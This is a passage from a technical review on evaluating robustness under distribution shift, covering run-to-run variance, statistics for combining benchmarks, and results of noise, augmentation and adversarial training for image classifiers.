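Smaller proxy runs can give a rough estimate of the spread. A team might train ten small models for each method, measure s on the stress conditions, and check whether the gain from the full-scale run is large compared with s. The small models need full training, though. Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks had a true standard deviation of 0.52 points after four passes through the data and 0.033 after 64, so proxies that stop early can greatly exaggerate the spread. Fine-tuning a shared pretrained network many times can understate it. Picard thinks this made his ImageNet ranges too narrow, because only the last layer and the course of training varied.

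Model size can also change the spread across runs. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. On a test set with no deliberate shift, the true standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger one. A report should therefore present a proxy estimate as a rough guide.

For yes-or-no tasks under nominal conditions, the spread between runs can be estimated without repeating them. Jordan shows that even if all seeds are equally good, test accuracy should vary between runs with a standard deviation of about √(e/(2n)), where e is the error rate and n is the number of test items. This closely matched the spread on 511 tasks made from CIFAR-10. With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 items, the standard deviation is 0.7 points, so a 1-point difference between two single runs is not evidence that one is better. The formula relies on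 a kind of calibration in which, if 30% of runs label a group of pictures "cat", about 30% of those pictures are cats. A shift in conditions can break this calibration, so the formula can't replace repeated runs under stress.

If none of this is possible, the claim has to be weaker. A 30-point gain on noisy photographs in a single run is good evidence that noise training helps, since ordinary differences between seeds are much smaller for such networks. A gain of 1 point is only enough reason to run the experiment again.

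### Averages and intervals in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, one extraordinary run can dominate an average over many tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which puts the scores from all tasks and runs on a common scale, pools them, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the scores 0.10, 0.42, 0.48, 0.50, 0.55, 0.58, 0.61 and 3.90, the plain mean is 0.89, which is higher than seven of the eight scores, while the interquartile mean is 0.53. The median is almost the same here, but it tends to vary more from one set of runs to the next because it depends only on the one or two middle scores.

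To get an interval, they use a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as there were originally, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the new collection.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling runs separately within each task keeps the mix of tasks constant, so the interval covers new training runs on the same tasks but not other benchmarks. Resampling also can't make up for having very few runs. On a single task with three runs, every resample is drawn from those three scores, so the interval never extends beyond the best and worst of them.

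When resampling to assess a change in the gap, the analyst should keep each run's nominal and stress scores together and recalculate the full difference between the two methods for every resample.

The interquartile mean can hide failures that matter for robustness. If a walking robot's policy falls over in one training run out of five, that is a serious problem, but nearly all of those failures are in the lowest quarter of scores, which the measure discards. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each possible threshold, which keeps the failed runs visible.

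## Why one benchmark is not enough

More training runs make a result on one benchmark more precise, but they don't show whether the method would work on another. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of training models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In one benchmark, HAC, models learned to recognise actions such as eating and running from two of three kinds of performer (humans, animals and cartoon characters) and were tested on the third. One of the nine methods, SimMMDG, came first or second under each of three seeds, so its good result wasn't due to one lucky run. But on another task, judging whether a speaker's opinion was positive or negative, it averaged 64.7%, compared with 65.6% for ordinary training.

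A benchmark is itself one draw from all the shifts a method might have to handle. Suppose the true gain from a method varies between benchmarks with standard deviation B, and let e be the standard error of the measured gain on each. If a team tests on m benchmarks, the average gain it finds will differ from the average over all such benchmarks with a standard error of

√( (B² + e²) / m )

Extra seeds reduce e but have no effect on B. If B is 2 points and accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point for each method, the errors are as follows:

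| Design | Runs per method | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark, 3 seeds | 3 | 2.2 points |
| One benchmark, 100 seeds | 100 | 2.0 points |
| Five benchmarks, 3 seeds each | 15 | 1.0 point |

A team with only one benchmark also has no way of estimating B, so it can't tell how large this error is.

### The large comparisons of 2020 to 2022

Four studies of image classifiers showed how much results vary between benchmarks. They used networks that are small by current standards, so their rankings of methods are now mostly of historical interest.

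*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, the suite mentioned earlier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for unfamiliar sources. They used seven image collections, each with several sources, and left one source out of training at a time. They tried 20 random settings for each combination of method and left-out source, then repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

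When models were chosen by accuracy on the training sources, ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the left-out sources and the best specialised method averaged 67.2%. Under two other selection rules, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. The paper's version of ordinary training also beat the best published result on each of the four collections for which the paper lists one. That comparison was not like for like, because the paper's version used a larger network and stronger augmentation than most earlier work. The paper notes that the specialised methods might benefit from these too.

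The averages conceal larger differences. Here are the results for Mixup, which trains on blends of pictures from different sources:

| Collection | Ordinary training | Mixup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 52.0% | 51.9% | −0.1 |
| Rotated digits | 98.0% | 98.1% | +0.1 |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 77.4% | 77.7% | +0.3 |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.3% | −1.4 |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 67.5% | 69.0% | +1.5 |
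| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.2% | 48.9% | +1.7 |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 39.6% | −1.6 |

Mixup appeared to work on Office-Home and Terra Incognita but to do harm on PACS and DomainNet, so a team that tested on only one of these pairs would have reached a conclusion that depended on which pair it chose.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, proposed an explanation for such disagreements, which is that the collections contain different kinds of shift. They measured the diversity shifts and correlation shifts described at the start. Let z be a feature that doesn't determine the label, such as the background of a photograph, and let p and q be the training and test distributions. When z takes separate values, their definitions become

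D_div = ½ · Σ_{z in S} |p(z) − q(z)|

D_cor = ½ · Σ_{z in T} √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|

Here S contains the values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions, and T contains those that occur in both. If half of the test photographs show night scenes and none of the training photographs do, D_div is 0.25. To illustrate correlation shift, suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and 95% of each kind appear on the matching background in training but only 50% do in the test. Both backgrounds occur in both distributions, so D_div is 0, but D_cor is 0.45.

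Ye and colleagues compared 15 specialised methods with ordinary training on four collections dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. A method scored +1 on a collection if its accuracy was above the error bar for ordinary training, −1 if it was below, and 0 otherwise. No method had a positive total score on both kinds of shift. The three methods with positive totals on the diversity shifts had negative totals on the correlation shifts, and two others showed the reverse.

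These scores are crude. On PACS, the method SagNet got a full point for scoring 81.6% against 81.5% for ordinary training, because the error bar for ordinary training rounds to 0.0. Without that point, SagNet's total on the diversity shifts would have been 0. Ye and colleagues warn that the totals don't show that one method is definitely better than another.

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022) controlled the shifts by choosing which combinations of image attributes, such as shape and colour, to put in the training data. They created three shifts on each of six datasets: an attribute correlated with the label, some values of an attribute were rare, or some values were missing. They tested 19 methods and trained more than 85,000 models.

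The best method depended on the shift. When an attribute was correlated with the label, a network that learned to change that attribute's value in images gave the most consistent gains. When some values were rare, pretraining on ImageNet did best. When values were missing, pretraining and the standard ImageNet augmentations did best. The results also varied between datasets and attributes, and the researchers found no easy way to pick the best method in advance.

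Wiles and colleagues contrast their large gains from pretraining and augmentation with DomainBed's results. The two studies are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because DomainBed's baseline already included much of what Wiles and colleagues counted as progress. On every dataset except the two made up of digits, its ordinary training fine-tuned a standard pretrained network with several augmentations.

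Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, covered the most ground. They took 36 datasets from ten tasks, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks on one dataset each, and tested them on others with the same classes. This gave 172 pairs of nominal and shifted data, which showed four typical patterns:

| Relation between nominal and shifted accuracy | Example (training data to test data) |
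|---|---|
| Both rise together | Clip art to sketches |
| Nominal accuracies are nearly equal, shifted ones differ widely | Sketches to photographs |
| Shifted accuracy is close to zero for every network | Infographics to quick drawings |
| No clear relation | One wildlife camera location to another |

Several conclusions that earlier papers presented as general therefore held only for some pairs. A relation could even reverse, as when networks whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly did better under shift on the wildlife photographs but worse on satellite images. Wenzel and colleagues never saw shifted accuracy fall systematically as nominal accuracy rose, although Teney and colleagues did.

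Accuracy on other shifted datasets from the same task best predicted accuracy on a new shifted dataset, and it added information beyond nominal accuracy. Accuracy on computer-generated corruptions mostly repeated the information in nominal accuracy. A team that can't test its model under the real conditions of use will therefore usually learn more from testing on several natural shifts than on a longer list of corruptions.

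### Results from 2026

Dong and colleagues show that the problem remains. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets, with the same data splits, tuning effort and selection rule for every method. Among these datasets, EPIC-Kitchens contains first-person videos from different kitchens, and HUST contains vibration and sound recordings of motors running at different speeds. For EPIC-Kitchens and HAC, the models used video and sound. The table shows by how many percentage points five of the methods beat ordinary training.

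| Method | EPIC-Kitchens | HAC | HUST | Speakers' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOOSA | +4.0 | +2.0 | +8.3 | +1.0 |
| JAT | +3.2 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| SimMMDG | +3.7 | +1.9 | +3.9 | −1.0 |
| MBCD | +5.1 | +1.2 | −0.8 | −3.3 |
| GMP | +2.9 | −0.2 | +7.6 | −3.3 |

MBCD was the best of all nine methods on EPIC-Kitchens and the worst on HUST. Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains. That seems to slightly understate the gains from MOOSA, which beat ordinary training on all four tasks, by 8 points on one of them. But when the researchers switched the underlying networks to transformers for video and sound, MOOSA scored about one point below ordinary training on both EPIC-Kitchens and HAC.

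The largest reversal came from a large CLIP model used zero-shot. It scored 91.1% on HAC, 20 points above the best of the nine methods, but only 33.0% on EPIC-Kitchens, where ordinary training scored 59.8%. HAC mainly tests whether a model can handle changes in visual style, and CLIP's pretraining data probably included plenty of animals and cartoons. EPIC-Kitchens requires a model to tell apart similar hand movements. Someone who tested only on HAC could conclude that large pretrained models had nearly solved the problem.

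Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, report equally clear reversals in worst-group accuracy. They changed both the mix of groups and the items within the smallest group. For example, blond men never wore glasses in the training photographs of celebrities but always did in the test. SSA, XRM and PG-DRO all guess which group each training item belongs to, then give the worst group extra weight. These are the averages over three runs:

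| Method | Coloured digits | Celebrities | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.6% | 25.0% | 36.8% |
| SSA | 70.0% | 58.6% | 27.4% |
| XRM | 68.8% | 51.4% | 25.9% |
| PG-DRO | 64.3% | 66.7% | 16.1% |

All three methods appear very successful on the two image benchmarks, but they did worse than ordinary training at recognising toxic comments. PG-DRO would still come out ahead in a plain average over the three benchmarks, at 49% against 21%.

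### Faults inside a benchmark

The way a benchmark is built can also make its results misleading. Waterbirds is a common test for spurious correlations. As *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes, its makers cut birds out of photographs from the CUB collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. The other 5% of each form two minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) reports 4,795 training photographs, so the two minority groups together contain only about 240.

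Labelling errors distort small groups more than large ones. If 1% of the background labels are wrong in a set of 10,000 training photographs with the same 95% to 5% split, 95 of the 9,500 majority photographs will be recorded in the minority groups, and 5 of the 500 real minority photographs will be recorded in the majority groups. The recorded minority groups then contain 590 photographs, 16% of which don't belong there. A method that puts extra weight on these groups also puts extra weight on the mislabelled photographs.

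The bird labels aren't perfect either. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) obtained corrected labels for CUB and removed 252 photographs whose correct label was not one of the collection's 200 species. Waterbirds only distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, so most confusions between similar species probably do no harm there.

Small groups also make scores noisy. Waterbirds has about 1,200 photographs for choosing between models. If the four groups were equally large, each would have 300, and a measured accuracy of 85% would have a standard error of about 2 points. There are fewer waterbirds than landbirds, so the error for the waterbird groups is larger. Researchers commonly choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on these photographs, so the choice depends partly on chance.

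Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on the weight given to each group. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds, but *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) weights the groups by their shares in the training data. A model that scores 98% on the majority groups and 70% on the minority groups averages 84% with an even split and 96.6% with the training shares. Teams that rebuild the dataset with a different random seed may also get slightly different images, so two published scores might come from different test sets.

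The choice of sources can also change how robust a method looks. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) examines Colored MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits in two colours. The colour usually agrees with the label in two of its three sources and usually disagrees in the third. Standard methods do well when one of the first two is held out for testing, but fail badly when the third is, because colour usually agrees with the label in both of the sources they were trained on. Adding another source where colour agrees with the label leaves the worst accuracy far below the median, while adding one where it disagrees brings the two much closer together.

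A benchmark on which nominal accuracy almost fully predicts stress accuracy, such as the second ImageNet test set, may reward models for relying on spurious correlations. If such a correlation holds in both the nominal and the stress data, a model that relies on it will be more accurate on both. The benchmark can still be useful to someone who only wants the most accurate model under those conditions.

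Averages within a benchmark can also hide reversals. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists results for each of the four camera locations in Terra Incognita. Mixup averaged 54.4%, compared with 53.0% for ordinary training. It gained 8.2 and 1.7 points at two locations and lost 1.1 and 3.2 at the others, so one location accounts for the whole average gain. The paper also lists a rerun of ordinary training that averaged 48.6%. This is 4.4 points below the other ordinary training result, a difference about three times the gain from Mixup.

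A single benchmark can dominate a larger average in the same way. IRM is a training method designed to find features that predict the label equally well in every source. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models by their accuracy on the left-out source, IRM averaged 69.2% across seven collections, against 68.9% for ordinary training. It was 11.7 points ahead on the coloured digits, which have the kind of shift IRM was meant to handle, but an average of 1.8 points behind on the other six.

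### How to combine several benchmarks

An experiment's report should list the gain on every benchmark, with its standard error, before any average. In an invented example, a team trains a road-sign classifier on altered photographs and compares it with a control on five benchmarks. Each gain has a standard error of 1 point.

| Benchmark | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| New country | +6.0 points |
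| New camera | +1.0 |
| Night | +3.0 |
| Rain | +0.5 |
| Damaged signs | +4.5 |

The simplest summary is the number of benchmarks with a positive gain. If the training made no difference, each gain would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so five positive results out of five would occur with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. That result would be reasonable evidence that the training usually helps. Four or more positive results out of five would occur 19% of the time. With only four benchmarks, even four positive results would have a probability of 1 in 16, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

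Counting gains gives a half-point gain in rain the same weight as a 6-point gain in a new country. Counting also requires choosing the method before seeing the results. A method that does nothing, if chosen in advance, would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching MOOSA's four gains out of four. But among eight independent methods that do nothing, at least one would match it about 40% of the time.

A random-effects model also uses the sizes of the gains. It assumes that the true gain on each benchmark is a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation B, and that each measurement adds its own error e. When all the standard errors are equal, the calculation is short:

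1. The average gain is 3.0 points, which is the estimate of μ.
2. The variance of the five gains is 5.4.
3. Measurement error accounts for e² = 1 of this, so B² is 4.4 and B is about 2.1 points. (If the subtraction gives a negative number, B² is set to 0.)
4. The standard error of the average is √(5.4/5), or 1.04 points.
5. With five benchmarks, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side, so it runs from about 0.1 to 5.9 points.

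When the standard errors differ, each benchmark gets a weight of 1/(B² + e²), using its own e, so precise results count for more.

The interval from 0.1 to 5.9 covers the average gain over many similar benchmarks. Somebody about to use the classifier in fog wants to know about one new benchmark, which requires a prediction interval:

μ ± t · √( B² + SE² )

Here SE is the standard error of the average, and t is 2.78 again. The result is 3.0 ± 6.5 points, or −3.5 to +9.5. The training helped on all five benchmarks and helps on average, but it could still do harm on the next one.

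Four times as many training runs and test items would halve e but shrink the prediction interval only from ±6.5 to about ±6.4. With ten benchmarks and the same B, the interval would be about ±5.0. Adding more benchmarks can't bring it below about ±4.1, because the true gains differ that much. To narrow it further, the team would have to find out what distinguishes the new country from rain and use that to predict the gain in fog.

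Mixup's seven differences from ordinary training in DomainBed average +0.1 points. If we ignore the small measurement errors, the same method gives a prediction interval for an eighth collection of about −3.3 to +3.4, so the data give no reason to expect either a gain or a loss.

These calculations assume that the benchmarks are independent draws, which is rarely fully true. DomainBed has two sets of altered digits, and both PACS and DomainNet contain sketches and paintings. Many datasets can also share one kind of shift. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared two models for tabular data, one built from smooth curves and one from decision trees, on 40 datasets. For each dataset, they used an automatic search to cut out a region of the data, trained on the rest and tested on that region. The smooth model's performance dropped significantly less. The 40 datasets provide good evidence about gaps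 in the training data but none about spurious correlations, and the researchers say they studied only diversity shift. Claiming general robustness requires benchmarks for both kinds of shift.

The number of benchmarks to plan for follows from the same formula as the number of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain Δ, a team needs about

m = 7.85 · (B² + e²) / Δ²

If B is 2 points, the average gain is 2 points, and we use three seeds as in the opening example, this gives about nine benchmarks, plus a few more to allow for the small sample. Unlimited seeds would only reduce the nine to eight.

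### When one benchmark is enough

An engineer may object that a system with a single job only has to succeed on a benchmark that samples the conditions in which it will work, and that results on other benchmarks are a distraction. A lung disease detector, for example, doesn't need to recognise sketches of dogs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly argue that someone who really wanted to classify cartoons would collect some labelled cartoons. They suggest that researchers use more realistic tasks, such as medical imaging across hospitals or driving across cities.

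The objection is right when the claim is limited to those conditions and the sample is fair. Suppose a company runs 40 hospitals and wants to know whether a new training method improves its detector there. It could choose 12 at random, collect recent images from each, and compare the new model with the control. This is one benchmark, but it contains 12 draws from the conditions of use. Hospitals replace benchmarks in the formulas above, so the company can estimate how much the gain varies and what to expect at a hospital it didn't test. Testing all 40 would eliminate sampling error from the choice of hospitals.

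A benchmark with one unfamiliar hospital, such as the tumour images in WILDS, doesn't meet this condition, however many images it contains. A sample of the 12 hospitals that were easiest to persuade doesn't meet it either, because those hospitals may also have the newest scanners. The company must also check rare but serious cases separately if a random sample would contain too few of them.

The sample also has to stay representative. Results on this year's images are weak evidence of performance on a scanner the company will buy next year, and no test can show in advance that conditions won't change. A company that expects such changes needs more benchmarks for them, or a new sample whenever they occur.

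## Results for image classifiers

Training on altered photographs works well when the test photographs are altered in the same way. The gains shrink and become harder to predict when the test uses another type of corruption, and they often vanish when the photographs come from a new source.

### Networks that beat people on one distortion

Geirhos and colleagues first compared networks with people. In a dark laboratory, volunteers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or truck. The experiments covered 12 kinds of distortion and 82,880 trials. Three networks pretrained on ImageNet did about as well as the volunteers when only the colours changed, but the volunteers did better on every other distortion, including noise, blur and rotation.

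The researchers then trained ResNet-50-type networks from scratch, one for each of nine conditions: ordinary colour, greyscale, low contrast, blur, a filter that keeps only fine detail, phase noise (which scrambles how the parts of a picture line up), rotation, uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise. Each network beat the human volunteers by a wide margin on the condition it was trained on, wherever human results were available. An ordinary network can therefore learn to recognise very noisy pictures. The comparison favoured the networks, which made 100 passes through about a fifth of ImageNet, while the volunteers had ten minutes of practice.

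Compared with training on ordinary colour pictures, training on one distortion slightly improved performance on a few of the others and worsened it on some. Most strikingly, the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look much alike to people.

Uniform noise seemed to be one of the hardest distortions, so Geirhos and colleagues added it to the training of every network. Half of each network's training pictures had uniform noise and the other half had another distortion. These networks did better than those trained on a single distortion, including on a few distortions they had never trained on. But they also trained for 200 passes instead of 100. A network trained on uniform noise alone also improved with 200 passes, so the longer training may explain most of the gain. Even training on eight conditions left accuracy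 at 11% to 14% on the kind of noise left out of training, as described at the start.

### Noise training that did transfer

Rusak and colleagues got a much better result with ResNet-50 two years later. Their paper also compares two ways of choosing the noise strength, which shows that the best training for a seen shift may not be the best for unseen ones. One network trained on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Another trained on the five strengths that ImageNet-C itself uses, which run from 0.08 to 0.38. These are their accuracies in per cent:

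| Corruption | Plain network | Trained at strength 0.5 | Trained at the five test strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 67 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 | 64 |
| Frosted glass | 27 | 38 | 33 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | 60 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 43 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 | 34 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 45 |
| Average of all 12 types that are not noise | 42.3 | 47.1 | 45.2 |

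The first network was trained at a strength of 0.5, which is above every strength in the test, so its 29-point gain on Gaussian noise was entirely at severities it had not seen in training. Training at the test's strengths added another 9 points on Gaussian noise but cut the average gain on the other 12 corruptions from 4.8 points to 2.9.

Outside the noise family, noise training helped most with frosted glass, pixelation, JPEG compression and defocus blur, all of which destroy or scramble fine detail. It did not help with fog and brightness, which mostly change large areas smoothly. This pattern would be expected if strong noise forces a network to rely less on fine detail. That would also explain why stronger noise transferred better, since it hides more detail. The evidence that stronger noise transfers better is thin, however, because it comes from single networks and the researchers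 chose the strength by its ImageNet-C results.

Combining noise with a different kind of alteration narrowed some of the gaps. When Rusak and colleagues added photographs repainted in the styles of other pictures, accuracy rose from 44% to 57% on fog and from 39% to 53% on altered contrast, but fell from 47% to 41% on defocus blur. Training on repainted photographs without noise had given only 47% on fog and 43% on altered contrast.

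### How both results can hold

One difference is that Geirhos and colleagues used much stronger noise. They also cut each picture's contrast to 30% before adding noise, which made any given noise more than three times as strong relative to the picture. The standard deviation of their strongest uniform noise was about 1.7 times the picture's remaining range of tones. That ratio was 0.5 for the later team's training noise and at most 0.38 for the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

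But noise strength is probably not the whole explanation. The earlier networks trained on eight levels of uniform noise, including zero, and by this ratio five of the eight were no stronger than the noise in ImageNet-C. Much of their training therefore used mild noise, yet they still failed on the other type of noise.

The starting point may also matter, since only Rusak and colleagues began with an already trained network. Geirhos and colleagues trained most of their single-distortion networks without any ordinary colour images. Rusak and colleagues report that noise training worked less well from scratch than as fine-tuning, but they don't give the scores.

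The reported scores also differ in how easily they show a partial gain. ImageNet-C averages over five severities, so a network that improves only on mild impulse noise still gets a better average. Geirhos and colleagues tested their networks at every level of a much harsher scale, but their figures of 11% to 14% come from one intermediate level, where such a network might score no better than chance.

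No experiment has changed these factors one at a time across both set-ups, so their relative importance is unknown. The two papers are still compatible, since the earlier one shows that training on several distortions doesn't guarantee transfer even to a similar distortion, and the later one shows that the benefits of training a network that already works on moderate noise can transfer quite widely.

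### From computer-made to natural shifts

Even if noise training transfers widely within ImageNet-C, it may not help with unaltered photographs. Taori and colleagues looked for transfer to such photographs by testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 ordinary models, 86 with a measure meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. The computer-made conditions were 38 corruptions at various severities, repainted photographs, and adversarial attacks. Seven natural shifts used only unmodified images, such as the second ImageNet test set, objects photographed in unusual settings, and video frames.

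Many of the specially trained models had high effective robustness on the computer-generated corruptions, meaning that they did better than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But effective robustness on corruptions was a very weak predictor of effective robustness on the second ImageNet test set, with a correlation of 0.24. For adversarial attacks, the correlation with effective robustness on that test set was −0.05.

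The second ImageNet test set is a poor test of such transfer. Engstrom and colleagues later estimated that most of the drop in accuracy on it comes from how its makers selected photographs, which would leave little shift for training to fix. But Taori and colleagues also compared corruptions and attacks with the other natural shifts and reached similar conclusions.

Each corruption was checked separately, because an average over many could hide one that predicts performance on natural shifts well. None predicted performance on every natural shift, although accuracy under changed brightness or Gaussian blur was more informative than most. Models trained on changed brightness or blur still had no substantial effective robustness on natural datasets, so a corruption that is useful as a test may not be useful as training data.

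Art is a partial exception. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, a network trained with two augmentation methods (DeepAugment and AugMix) had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. An adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points, and its accuracy on the renditions was also 5.7 points higher than without adversarial training. Paintings and sculptures often lack the natural textures of a photograph, so training that reduces a network's reliance on texture could plausibly help on them but do little for ordinary photographs from a new source.

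### Why more varied data are different

Taori and colleagues found that only training on larger and more varied datasets gave effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains were small for the amount of data. On natural datasets, a network trained on 11,000 classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5 points. A very large network that also learned from 300 million Google pictures had 1.1 points, which reduced its drop on the second ImageNet test set from 8.6 points to 7.5. Quantity alone was not enough, since another network trained on the same 300 million pictures had −0.2 points.

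Two further experiments support this. The researchers trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's pictures, and on 125, 250 or 500 of its classes. Accuracy changed each time, but effective robustness on the second ImageNet test set didn't. Training a network on more pictures of the same kind seems to make it more accurate but not more robust. The most likely reason some of the larger datasets helped is their variety, though extra data may only start to help beyond the size of ImageNet, which these experiments couldn't test.

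Collecting varied data gives a network information that applying a chosen shift to existing data does not. A blurred copy of a dog photograph shows the same dog in the same garden from the same angle, so it mainly teaches the network to ignore blur. A new photograph adds information about dogs, because it may have a different breed, room, camera and time of day, in a combination that nobody had thought to specify.

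It is also harder to tell why training on varied data improves robustness. An experimenter who adds blur can train a control on the same photographs without blur. The networks trained on Instagram or Google pictures have no such control, and they often also differ from ordinary networks in size and training method. The new data may already contain the test shift, as with the sketches in CLIP's training data. Varied data are also harder to obtain. A team that knows its cameras produce blurred images can quickly blur its training photographs, whereas collecting a billion pictures is slow and might not fix the problem.

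### Adversarial training against other attacks

An attacker can choose a shift that the defender left out of training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how much protection remains in that case. They trained 48 ResNet-50 networks on 100 of ImageNet's classes, each against one of eight attacks at a single maximum size, then tested them against the other attacks.

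Two of the attacks change pixels directly. The L∞ attack limits the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 attack limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The six attacks held out for the main test are an L1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, and attacks that warp the picture, alter its JPEG compression, or add fog, snow or Gabor noise, a striped pattern. For each attack, a program searches for the most damaging version.

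A raw accuracy would depend heavily on how severe the attack is. For each attack A, Kang and colleagues therefore compare the network's accuracy with that of specialists trained against A:

UAR(A) = 100 · Σ_k Acc(A, ε_k) / Σ_k ATA(A, ε_k)

Here ε_1 to ε_6 are six attack sizes, Acc is the network's accuracy under attack, and ATA is the best accuracy that any network trained against A reached at that size. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as the best networks trained against A. The method is similar to the comparison with a target-trained model.

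| Training | Accuracy on clear photographs | L∞ score | L2 score | Average score, six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, size 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, size 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, size 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2 together, sizes 8 and 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

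Protection extends to attack sizes not used in training. The L∞ scores average over sizes from 1 to 32, and a network trained only on attacks up to size 1 scored 46.4, far above the 7.3 for ordinary training but well below the scores of networks trained on stronger attacks.

Training against one kind of attack also partly protects against others. Training against L2 raised the average score on the held-out attacks from 14.0 to 50.7, about half of what the specialists achieve. It helped substantially against every held-out attack except fog. Adding L∞, a similar attack, doubled the computing time and gave almost no extra protection, so it was no substitute for training against a different kind of attack.

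Testing only on the trained attack can hide a loss of robustness to other attacks. As the size of the L∞ attack used in training rose from 4 to 32, the L∞ score improved from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score on the held-out attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Testing only with small attacks can also mislead. One network trained against L2 attacks appeared to resist small warps but not large ones.

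Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the ordinary corruptions in ImageNet-C, and its average accuracy was 29.1%, compared with 39.2% for the plain network. It was more accurate than the plain network on pixelation (53.4% versus 44.8%) and JPEG compression (56.3% versus 53.4%), but much less accurate on fog (5.8% versus 45.8%) and altered contrast (7.8% versus 39.1%). A larger adversarially trained network, which also had a component to remove noise, showed similarly large drops on fog and contrast. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is also about 15 points less accurate on clear photographs, which explains part of the average loss but can't account for the full 40-point loss on fog.

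Training without searching for worst-case inputs can help a little against attacks. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix scored 23.2 on Kang and colleagues' six held-out attacks, compared with 13.2 for the plain version, and lost no accuracy on clear photographs. The best adversarially trained networks scored more than twice as high, so AugMix suits users who worry mainly about ordinary corruption and only slightly about attackers.

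### Fine-tuning large pretrained models

Most of these experiments used networks trained on ImageNet alone. Many systems now start from a model pretrained on far more data, and the old results may not apply to them. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a network that splits a picture into patches and relates them to one another) that Google had pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Their paper, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, studies ordinary blur and noise rather than attacks, despite its title.

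Gao and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of an image classifier on 10,000 photographs with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, at one of three severities, and tested them on 1,000 new photographs. The original model classified 64.9% of blurred photographs correctly. Copies trained on weak, medium and strong blur scored 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.3%. The test photographs appear to have had the strong blur. If so, the copy trained only on weak blur still achieved almost three quarters of the gain that came from training on strong blur. Copies trained on noise improved by similar amounts on noisy photographs.

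Training on blur barely changed accuracy on noisy photographs, and vice versa. Accuracy on clear photographs also barely changed, which suggests that the extra training alone explains little of the gain on blur. The study did not include a control trained on clear photographs to confirm this.

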